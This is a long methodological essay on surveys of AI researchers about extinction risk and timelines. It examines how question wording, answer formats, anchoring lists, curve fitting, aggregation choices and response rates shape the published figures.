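Asking about a less severe outcome doesn't necessarily lead more people to say it could happen. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, Michael and colleagues asked computational linguists whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Such a war could fall well short of extinction, yet 64% disagreed. In the AI Impacts survey a year later, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The two groups came from different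 fields, which may fully explain the difference. But the wording could also contribute, because "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, and someone who puts the chance at 5% could honestly agree or disagree.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words and did not ask for any probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors randomly chosen from their list, and they analyzed 4,260 of the completed questionnaires. The team sorted the 3,718 answers to the question about worries by hand. One team member read a tenth of them and proposed 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

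No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in the title of an article for general readers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

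The survey suggests that few researchers are *most* concerned about existential risk, but it doesn't measure how likely they think it is. If someone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending civilisation names misinformation as their main concern, they are counted in the 8.8% who chose misinformation, and their 5% estimate isn't recorded. The share naming existential risk could be 3% in a profession where everyone puts the danger at 10%, or 30% in one where most people put it at zero and a large minority is very worried.

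The two views go together among respondents to the AI Impacts survey, which produced the 5% median. About half of them rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers think the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, but people can be optimistic about AI and still see a risk of catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

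The 3.4% also depends on how the coders categorized answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although AI Impacts puts disempowerment in the same question as extinction. The five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could count in several categories and some of these worries have nothing to do with catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues do combine categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. A fair comparison is therefore between nearly 25% and at most 12%. Their main point still holds, since most researchers worry chiefly about what people will do with AI, but "only 3%" exaggerates the contrast.

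Asking people to name a worry also gives different results from showing them a list. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers choose from a list of negative impacts, and the use of data without consent was among the three most popular choices. In the open question, privacy got 4.0% and training data 1.1%. Many researchers who select a problem from a list don't think of it first, or don't put it first, when asked an open question, and the same may be true of extinction.

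An open question shows what is on people's minds before a surveyor has suggested anything, and it doesn't require anyone to invent a probability. But it can't show how likely people think an outcome is, or how many would call it serious. A probability question captures how likely people think an outcome is, but the answers don't distinguish someone who has worried about the subject for years from someone who first considered it when asked.

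O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that the AI Impacts wording leaves no room for other ways of seeing the risks. That is a fair criticism of the extinction questions, but less fair to the whole survey, which included the eleven scenarios and a space where 115 people added others. Their complaint that such questions hide the variety of researchers' opinions is harder to accept. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and they published a chart of 800 individual answers to show the variation.

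### Does the question plant the idea?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argues that framing questions this way itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

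Grace replies to such complaints in the FAQ by pointing out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers before seeing any mention of extinction, even as an example. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the survey is only about extinction, but it doesn't quite answer Dietterich's objection. The other half read about extinction without first answering those questions, and the list of everyday risks included an AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe. Other questions were about respondents' opinions of the argument that AI will set off an explosion of technological progress, and of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that advanced AI will give us "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". These are standard arguments in the debate about existential risk, so Dietterich describes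 that part of the questionnaire accurately.

It is unclear whether the theme changed anyone's answers. Respondents did not simply go along with it. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". But Grace's best evidence against self-selection, the 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, supports Dietterich's argument. People with no prior opinion are the most likely to take a hint from the question and assume that a surveyor who asks about extinction must put the chance at a few per cent.

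Answers to the general question give a rough idea of how much suggestive wording could matter. That question lists extinction as an example at one end of a balanced range of outcomes, with human flourishing at the other. Its mean is 9%, compared with 16.2% for the all-causes question, and the share of people giving at least 10% is nine percentage points lower. If suggestive wording accounts for the whole difference, it nearly doubles the mean and doesn't change the median. It probably accounts for less, because requiring answers to add up to 100% would also lower the general question's mean. AI Impacts could test the objection much more directly by comparing the general-question answers of people who saw the everyday risks first with those of people who did not. Grace's reply doesn't include that comparison.

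### Slower, or just not faster

Surveys often use questions about the pace of AI development as a proxy for questions about danger, and these are at least as sensitive to wording. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". It told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about a rival racing ahead. 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster.

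O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked whether people agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reported under the words "Slow down" that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. But disagreeing doesn't imply wanting AI development to slow down, because someone content with the current speed would also disagree, and someone who wants somewhat faster but not reckless progress might too.

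More than half the researchers in the survey that Sandle covered on 7 November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, compared with 35% who wanted slower progress in 2023. Opinion may have changed over those three years, as AI advanced very quickly, but the wording could also explain some of the difference. "Frontier" limits the question to the most powerful systems, so a researcher who works on medical imaging can favour a halt that would not affect their own work. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a modest delay with those who want a ban. Measuring a change in opinion would require the exact question, the list of people invited and the response rate, as well as answers to the same question from a comparable group in an earlier year.

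Even within one survey, the choice of cut-off can change the impression readers get. A journalist could truthfully write from the 2023 answers that only about a third of AI researchers want slower progress, or that about three in five don't want it to go any faster.

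## Do number formats and suggested figures pull the answers?

The wordings compared so far changed the median estimate of catastrophe by at most a factor of two. The Forecasting Research Institute changed a median estimate by a factor of 750,000 by using a different answer format and a list of examples. The institute wanted ordinary people's answers to compare with those from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast and debated risks to humanity.

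The study recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity will be extinct by 2100 and that AI will have caused it. It then gave the same people a different questionnaire. They first read a list of ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

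| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the second questionnaire, the median respondent thought extinction caused by AI was a third as likely as a given newborn growing up to be president. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this result in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The public's earlier percentages had been between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so Karger at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by consulting either group. The second set of answers raised the more worrying question of whether the experts' figures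 would also fall sharply.

### Format or examples?

The format and the examples changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the answers. Asking the same people twice is a third possible cause, since they may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The examples probably account for part of the effect. The institute later tried a list without the rarest events, and Karger says several people gave the lowest probability still on it. Whether they badly misjudged the risk or only meant that it was very low, their answers depended on where the list stopped.

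The number format may also matter. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when they read "5%" than when they read "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express a given level of worry might therefore give a higher probability in percentages than in odds. That matches the direction of the XPT result, but the research concerns numbers people read, not numbers they produce, and it is hard to believe such an effect could reach a factor of hundreds of thousands. The review also advises against comparing risks in "1 in X" form when X differs, which the institute's list invited people to do.

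Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples did more to lower the answers. One expected odds to lower them even with very few examples, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another thought the examples mattered more and proposed a test in which one group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see everyday events written as odds, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6). If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the examples would be the cause, and if only the second group did, the format would be.

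Medians for extinction can also vary widely when the wording stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several online studies about the chance of extinction within 50 years. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports that two samples of more than 200 people answered identically worded questions with medians of 1% and 0.00001%, a factor of 100,000. The means across Greenberg's studies ranged only from 11% to 18%. A gap between common answers, like the one between 5% and 10% among AI researchers, lets a few people move the median a long way. Here the gap may have been far wider, with some people giving large probabilities and others considering extinction practically impossible.

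Greenberg's respondents chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. The lowest option in a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so the survey's median could not have been below 1%, whatever respondents believed.

The same fragility may have exaggerated the drop in the institute's survey. Half the sample answered 5% or more the first time, and half answered 1 in 15 million or less the second time. At the extreme, these could be different people, if those who first answered 5% or more kept their high estimates while those who had answered 1% or 2% switched to tiny ones. The institute questioned the same people twice, so comparing each person's two answers would show how many abandoned a high estimate.

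### Why neither answer is the true one

Few respondents can have meant the lower answer, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction by 2100, even though they gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. It works out at about 1 in 1.2 billion per year from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered viruses. A species facing that risk every year would survive for more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed.

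There is also a general reason to distrust very small probabilities, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving its chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

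Suppose someone argues that the risk of extinction is 1 in 15 million and is 99.9% sure the argument is right. They think that if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which accounts for almost all of the new total of about 1 in 940,000. That total is sixteen times the original figure. Anyone defending 1 in 15 million would need to be far more than 99.9% sure of their argument, and people filling in an online survey are unlikely to have an argument they trust that much.

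The 5% answer also has weaknesses. Karger suspects that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because they rarely deal with events that unusual. Specialists have trouble with rare events even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to collect medical experts' probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The experts marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and were uncomfortable with how little guidance it gave them. When they had to put several answers on the same line, they tended to space the marks to look neat. Asking them to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics didn't solve the problem. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, so they found it hard or impossible to picture that many cases, and it is even harder to picture a hundred civilisations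 that develop advanced AI.

People also like round numbers, which probably explains why so few AI researchers answered between 5% and 10%. Rounding discards useful information when forecasters are skilled. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) found that probabilities from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament became less accurate when they were put into coarser categories. Events would soon settle the tournament's questions, though, so this result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction from a 1-in-a-million chance. Rounding could easily turn a belief of 3% or 4% into an answer of 5%, but not a belief of one in a million, so critics of the expert estimates need a different explanation.

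### Are the researchers' answers inflated too?

The critics say that a request for a percentage makes people think of the numbers from 1 to 99, so even someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely gives a few per cent. One commenter on the institute's announcement wondered whether the median AI expert would have given a 1-in-50,000 chance of catastrophe in a different format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect than the public, because most of the experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. The commenter replied that even if the experts' figures fell by a factor of only 10,000, the difference would be huge.

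Katja Grace replies to the same concern in AI Impacts' FAQ. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, will enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for estimates far below 1%, but correcting them would not change the median.

The XPT offers some support for this. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, found that between 3% and 6% of the answers to each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of those zeros. Participants could also enter very small percentages. For AI-caused extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%.

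But Grace's argument depends on people having a tiny number in mind and then rounding it. Some may only feel that extinction is unlikely and choose a percentage that sounds low to them. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Khan may have meant that number literally, but if she just meant "probably not", someone who thinks the same way could certainly answer 5%.

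Grace's argument about the higher answers is more convincing. If 5% means less than 1%, she asks, what do 10% and 50% mean? In 2023, 47% of the researchers who answered the all-causes question put the risk at 10% or more. If those people meant what they wrote, the true median could be below 1% only if 50 of the other 53 in every hundred believed the risk was that low. The mean is even harder to explain away, because replacing every answer below 10% with zero would lower it from 16.2% to no less than about 11%. Critics must therefore argue that the high answers are inflated too, which is a much bigger claim than saying that people exaggerate small risks. Some high answers probably are inflated, because people may write 50% when they have no idea.

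Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, only one study has found the effect, and that its size is surprising. She adds that even if others confirm it, the lower answers may not be more reliable. The sums above support her on reliability, but the lack of confirmation is a weak defence, because it reflects a missing test rather than a failed replication. In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not tried the second questionnaire on experts or superforecasters, whose answers matter most, though it might. Greenberg's two medians didn't test the format, but they had shown years before the XPT that extinction estimates could be wildly unstable.

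*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 research plan that Karger worked on, has a section on choosing tools for eliciting probabilities. But the employee wrote that the team had spent little time on this particular effect and was surprised by its size. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among its topics for future research. By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Its early results suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger did not yet know whether the finding would hold.

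Grace's last argument is that if the effect were real and lasting, people would sharply lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events. But respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and because thinking about AI doesn't give people practice at judging rare events such as lightning strikes or lottery wins.

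A later project by the institute provides better evidence for Grace's view. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The sceptics put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, compared with the worried group's 25%, but their figure was 30,000 times higher than the answer the public gave when asked for odds. If careful thought led people to estimates of one in tens of millions, these sceptics should have been among the most likely to give such estimates.

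So the median AI researcher is unlikely to believe the risk is one in a million. But the AI Impacts data can't rule out that the percentage format blurred the difference between 1%, 2% and 5%.

### The figures forecasters saw first

Before forecasting AI risk, XPT participants read background material that listed results from earlier forecasts and expert surveys: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven results were 5%, and the AI experts' final median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%. Some critics concluded that the experts had been reluctant to move far from the listed figures. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated 10% as the pessimists' view and didn't want to go higher.

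The match suggests that the list may have influenced the AI experts, but it is less close than it first appears. Their median was 6% in their initial private forecasts and 3% in their final ones. The initial median is closer to the 5% on the list, so if the list influenced them, it probably did so at the start, and something else moved them afterwards. The superforecasters' arguments or the news may have changed their minds. About half the experts also dropped out before the end, so the two medians come from partly different groups.

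The superforecasters had the same list and began at 0.5%, a tenth of the list's most common figure. They may have been better at resisting an anchor, or they may have looked at where the numbers came from and given them little weight. Karger describes a debate in which an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. The expert was openly treating a published estimate as evidence, which may be a mistake but isn't anchoring. The final forecasts look the same either way.

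The experts might also have given similar answers without seeing a list of earlier estimates. Many of them knew the same arguments as the people who had produced those estimates, and some belonged to the same community. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which included no such list, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

The institute gave all participants the same list of estimates, so we can't measure how the list affected their forecasts. That would have required varying the list at random, for example by giving some participants mostly estimates near 0.05% and others mostly estimates near 10%. Even if the list changed nobody's forecast, the XPT experts' answers aren't fully independent support for the 5% in earlier surveys, because the experts had read those results before they answered.

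## How does the method of combining answers change the result?

Grace and colleagues got the published 50% date for HLMI, 2047, by averaging the curves they fitted to people's answers. Some of the choices in their method affect the result far more than others.

### From three answers to one curve

Before combining the answers, Grace and colleagues cleaned the data. Of about 17,800 answers on timing, they removed 568 that were incomplete and 555 in which the probability fell over time. It can't fall, because a milestone stays reached. They read "2033" as "in 10 years" and replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

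The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fit to each remaining set of three points is a curve that starts on the day of the survey and can have a long tail. Its formula is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k),

where t is the number of years from the survey, k controls the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a scaling term that helps make the total probability 1. The chance that the event has happened by year t, written F(t), is the area under the curve up to t. A computer tries values of k and θ until it finds the pair that minimises

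(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of the points but usually misses the third. In one example from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000, yet the squared-gap formula penalizes this error no more than a move from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the curves fit extremely poorly.

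Surprisingly, this hardly affects the combined forecast. The forecast changed little when Adamczewski tried a formula that penalises such errors more heavily (log loss), several other standard curves, and custom curves that pass through all three points. This may be because most of the original curves fit acceptably, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding the reason.

The shape of the curve matters more for an individual whose answers stop well short of 50%. In the fixed-years format, the median answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Suppose one person gave all three answers. A gamma curve that matches them to within a percentage point reaches 50% after about 160 years. A lognormal curve, another standard long-tailed shape, matches them equally well but takes about 230 years. AI Impacts didn't ask this half of the FAOL group about any year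 after 2073, so the published date of 2116 depends partly on curves extended far beyond their answers.

Surveyors could avoid fitting curves by reporting the raw answers, but then they couldn't combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. They would also struggle to compare surveys, because "within 20 years" means a different date in each one.

### From many curves to one date

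Averaging the curves means averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Another method takes the median of the years in which each person's curve reaches 50%. Three invented respondents show the difference, with straight lines between their answers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
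| Ana | 5 | 10 | 50 | 65% | 80% |
| Ben | 10 | 25 | 65 | 50% | 65% |
| Chloe | 80 | 200 | 500 | 3% | 5% |
| Average chance | | | | 39% | 50% |

The median of the three 50% years is 25, but the averaged curve doesn't reach 50% until year 40. If Chloe had answered "never", the median would still be 25, but the averaged curve would reach 50% in year 42.5.

Averaging the years themselves works much worse. It gives 78 years for the answers in the table, and over 33 million if Chloe's "never" becomes 100,000,000. In the real data, among people who answered with years, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000. Fewer than one "never" in a hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

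The median gives the same result whether it is taken across years or across probabilities. Ben is in the middle throughout, so the median curve is Ben's curve, which reaches 20% after about 14 years and 80% after 55. The averaged curve reaches 20% just before year 10 but can't reach 80% before year 170, because Chloe's low probabilities pull the average down. Adamczewski also found that the median curve starts later and finishes earlier than the averaged curve for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, which makes the forecast look more certain.

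For HLMI, the two methods give similar 50% dates, but the averaged curve's date is slightly earlier, which is the reverse of the invented example. Among people who answered with years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, and the averaged curve reached 50% at 17 years. Among those who answered with probabilities, the median answer reached 50% at 40 years and the averaged curve at 34.

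The choice between the median and the mean matters most when respondents split into camps. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The median can jump from one camp to the other when a few people change sides. The mean falls between the camps, where few respondents are, but it reflects the group's overall uncertainty. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for convenience, and reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

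### Should tasks and occupations share one date?

Adamczewski's biggest change is to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, treating "every task" and "all occupations" as two ways of asking about the same thing. More people answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
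|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's calculation for FAOL gives 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski would summarise the merged forecast as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 leaves out everyone who answered about occupations. Adamczewski's other changes barely move the 50% date for HLMI on its own, so the merger accounts for nearly all of the 26 years between 2047 and the merged 50% date of 2073. The switch to the median moved the 80% date from 2110 to 2103, even though adding a group with much later dates should have made it later.

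The argument for merging is that readers will remember only one number, and if they have a choice they will pick the one they like. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of these gave only HLMI, and one gave both. Seven is a small sample, but VentureBeat did the same in a headline that gave a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years, without mentioning occupations.

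However, the merged date has a serious weakness. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one group's answers are badly wrong, and a date between them is right only if the errors happen to cancel. If they describe different events, 2073 is not an estimate of when either will happen. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are also far apart, so anyone who objects to merging should object to that too. The point about consistency is reasonable, but those two formats at least use the same definition and instructions, while the HLMI and FAOL questions do not.

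Equal weighting is also a choice. Without it, the 1,714 HLMI answers would count for more than the 774 FAOL answers, and the merged date would be earlier.

Adamczewski's other proposal, to show how far respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The middle half of the merged group put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%, a spread that a single date doesn't show. Some of that spread comes from the questionnaires, since the same person might have given a much higher or lower number on a different version. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Showing the range for HLMI and FAOL separately would still reveal the disagreement, without producing a merged date that fits neither question.

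AI Impacts welcomed the reanalysis. It published Adamczewski's report on its own site, recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and plans to use the new code for later rounds of the survey. Anyone can download the code and try other analysis choices.

### Three averages for one risk

Combining answers about catastrophe doesn't require curves, because each respondent gives a single probability. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2% and the median is 5%.

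A third option is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.036,

which converts back to a probability of about 3.5%. Changing a single answer shows how differently the three measures behave.

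| | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 0.1% becomes 0% | 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 8.2% |

The mean is the right choice if one of the five researchers is correct and you have no idea which. It also suits decisions about how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm rises in proportion to probability. But it depends heavily on the highest answers, including any 50% from someone who only meant "I don't know".

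The mean also keeps probabilities consistent with one another. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The means (33.3% each) add up to 100%, while the geometric means of odds (32.5% each) add up to 97.5% and the medians (25% each) to 75%. Medians also fell short of 100% in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which asked about five possible outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians that Grace and colleagues quote from it are 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75%.

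You can't tell from a set of estimates alone whether their mean is a good guide, as two comments under the essay show. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case where the mean of the same ten numbers is the better guide. People estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine see a long sequence and guess 1 in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

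The geometric mean of odds makes sense when people who give extreme answers have good reasons for them. Commenters point out that it and the median have been more accurate than the mean on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, but those questions have known outcomes. In an extinction survey, a geometric mean would give the most influence to very small probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's two questionnaires showed that these are unstable.

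It also fails when answers are 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the result zero, and a 0% alongside a 100% leaves it undefined. Adamczewski couldn't use it for the timelines because, in almost any year, many people's curves are practically at 0% or 100%. Replacing extreme values with, say, 1% and 99% would avoid the problem, but the result would then depend on the replacements chosen.

None of the three measures works when people have separate evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two experts independently find evidence that lowers their estimates to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the combined probability should be 10%, lower than either expert's answer. AI researchers have mostly seen the same evidence, so combining their estimates this way would be hard to justify. For extinction surveys, it is best to report the mean, the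 median and the spread.

### What a news sentence leaves out

The all-causes question in the 2023 survey comes close to supporting the claim that "half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction", since 47% of the people who answered gave a chance of 10% or more.

That 47% is about 620 of 1,321 people. They come from the 15% of invited researchers who replied, so the sentence should say "half of respondents". Dividing 620 by the 18,459 people invited and reporting that only 3% are worried would be just as misleading, because most respondents never saw this version of the question. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

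The sentence also drops "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and omits that the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. It treats an answer of 10% the same as an answer of 90%. "Most respondents put the risk below 10%" would be just as true but leave the opposite impression. A fairer version is only slightly longer: "Of 1,321 AI researchers who answered, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16%, and 15% of those invited took the survey."

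Gizmodo's headline also hides the spread of answers by presenting 5%, the middle of a very wide range, as if researchers had agreed on it.

Lists of famous people's estimates have no denominator. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It says his position echoes others, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%. The article gives no deadline for Hinton's or Musk's figure. Hubinger's figure could easily be the most alarming of the three, even though it looks the lowest, because it covers only ten years.

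## Who answers, who does not, and can weighting repair the difference?

In 2023, 15% of the AI researchers whom AI Impacts reached answered its survey. O'Donovan and colleagues got usable answers from about 4% of the people they emailed. The results describe AI researchers in general only if those who didn't reply hold much the same views as those who did.

### Two lists of AI researchers

AI Impacts invited everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their names from arXiv, an archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, partly because people in companies and the public sector also use it. They took authors from four categories (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language) over a little more than four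 years. Their list could include a biologist who once used an image classifier, but the AI Impacts list would include that biologist only if they had published in one of its six selective venues in 2022.

Women made up 18% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, compared with about a tenth in the AI Impacts survey. A quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents said their job did not mostly involve AI.

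For timelines, the choice of list seems to matter little as long as everyone on it is a technical researcher. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 survey of machine-learning authors with one in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other specialists an almost identical question. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts and 2057 among the machine-learning authors. In 2023 the FAOL date differed by about six years between authors from the two original conferences and everyone else, a small gap compared with the 93-year wait. Nobody has compared the two lists in this way on the risk of catastrophe, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities.

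### One survey, two response rates

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Katja Grace gives 4% for the same survey in the AI Impacts FAQ. Both percentages are of the 99,516 people emailed, but O'Donovan and colleagues count everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4% matches the share whose answers they analysed.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | Share of working addresses | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Share of people emailed |
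|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 20,066 | – | 99,516 | 100% |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% | – | – |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15.0% | – | – |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14.4% | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 2,778 | 15.0% | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Grace compares the 4% with her own survey's 15%, which is a little unfair because the 15% includes people who answered only one question. The completion rate was 14.4% for the AI Impacts survey and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, so the AI Impacts rate was still nearly three times as high. O'Donovan and colleagues also don't report how many emails bounced. If 8% did, as in the AI Impacts survey, their rates would be slightly higher. Grace has a stronger complaint that a fifth of the completed questionnaires were left out of the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues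 explain only that they kept completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

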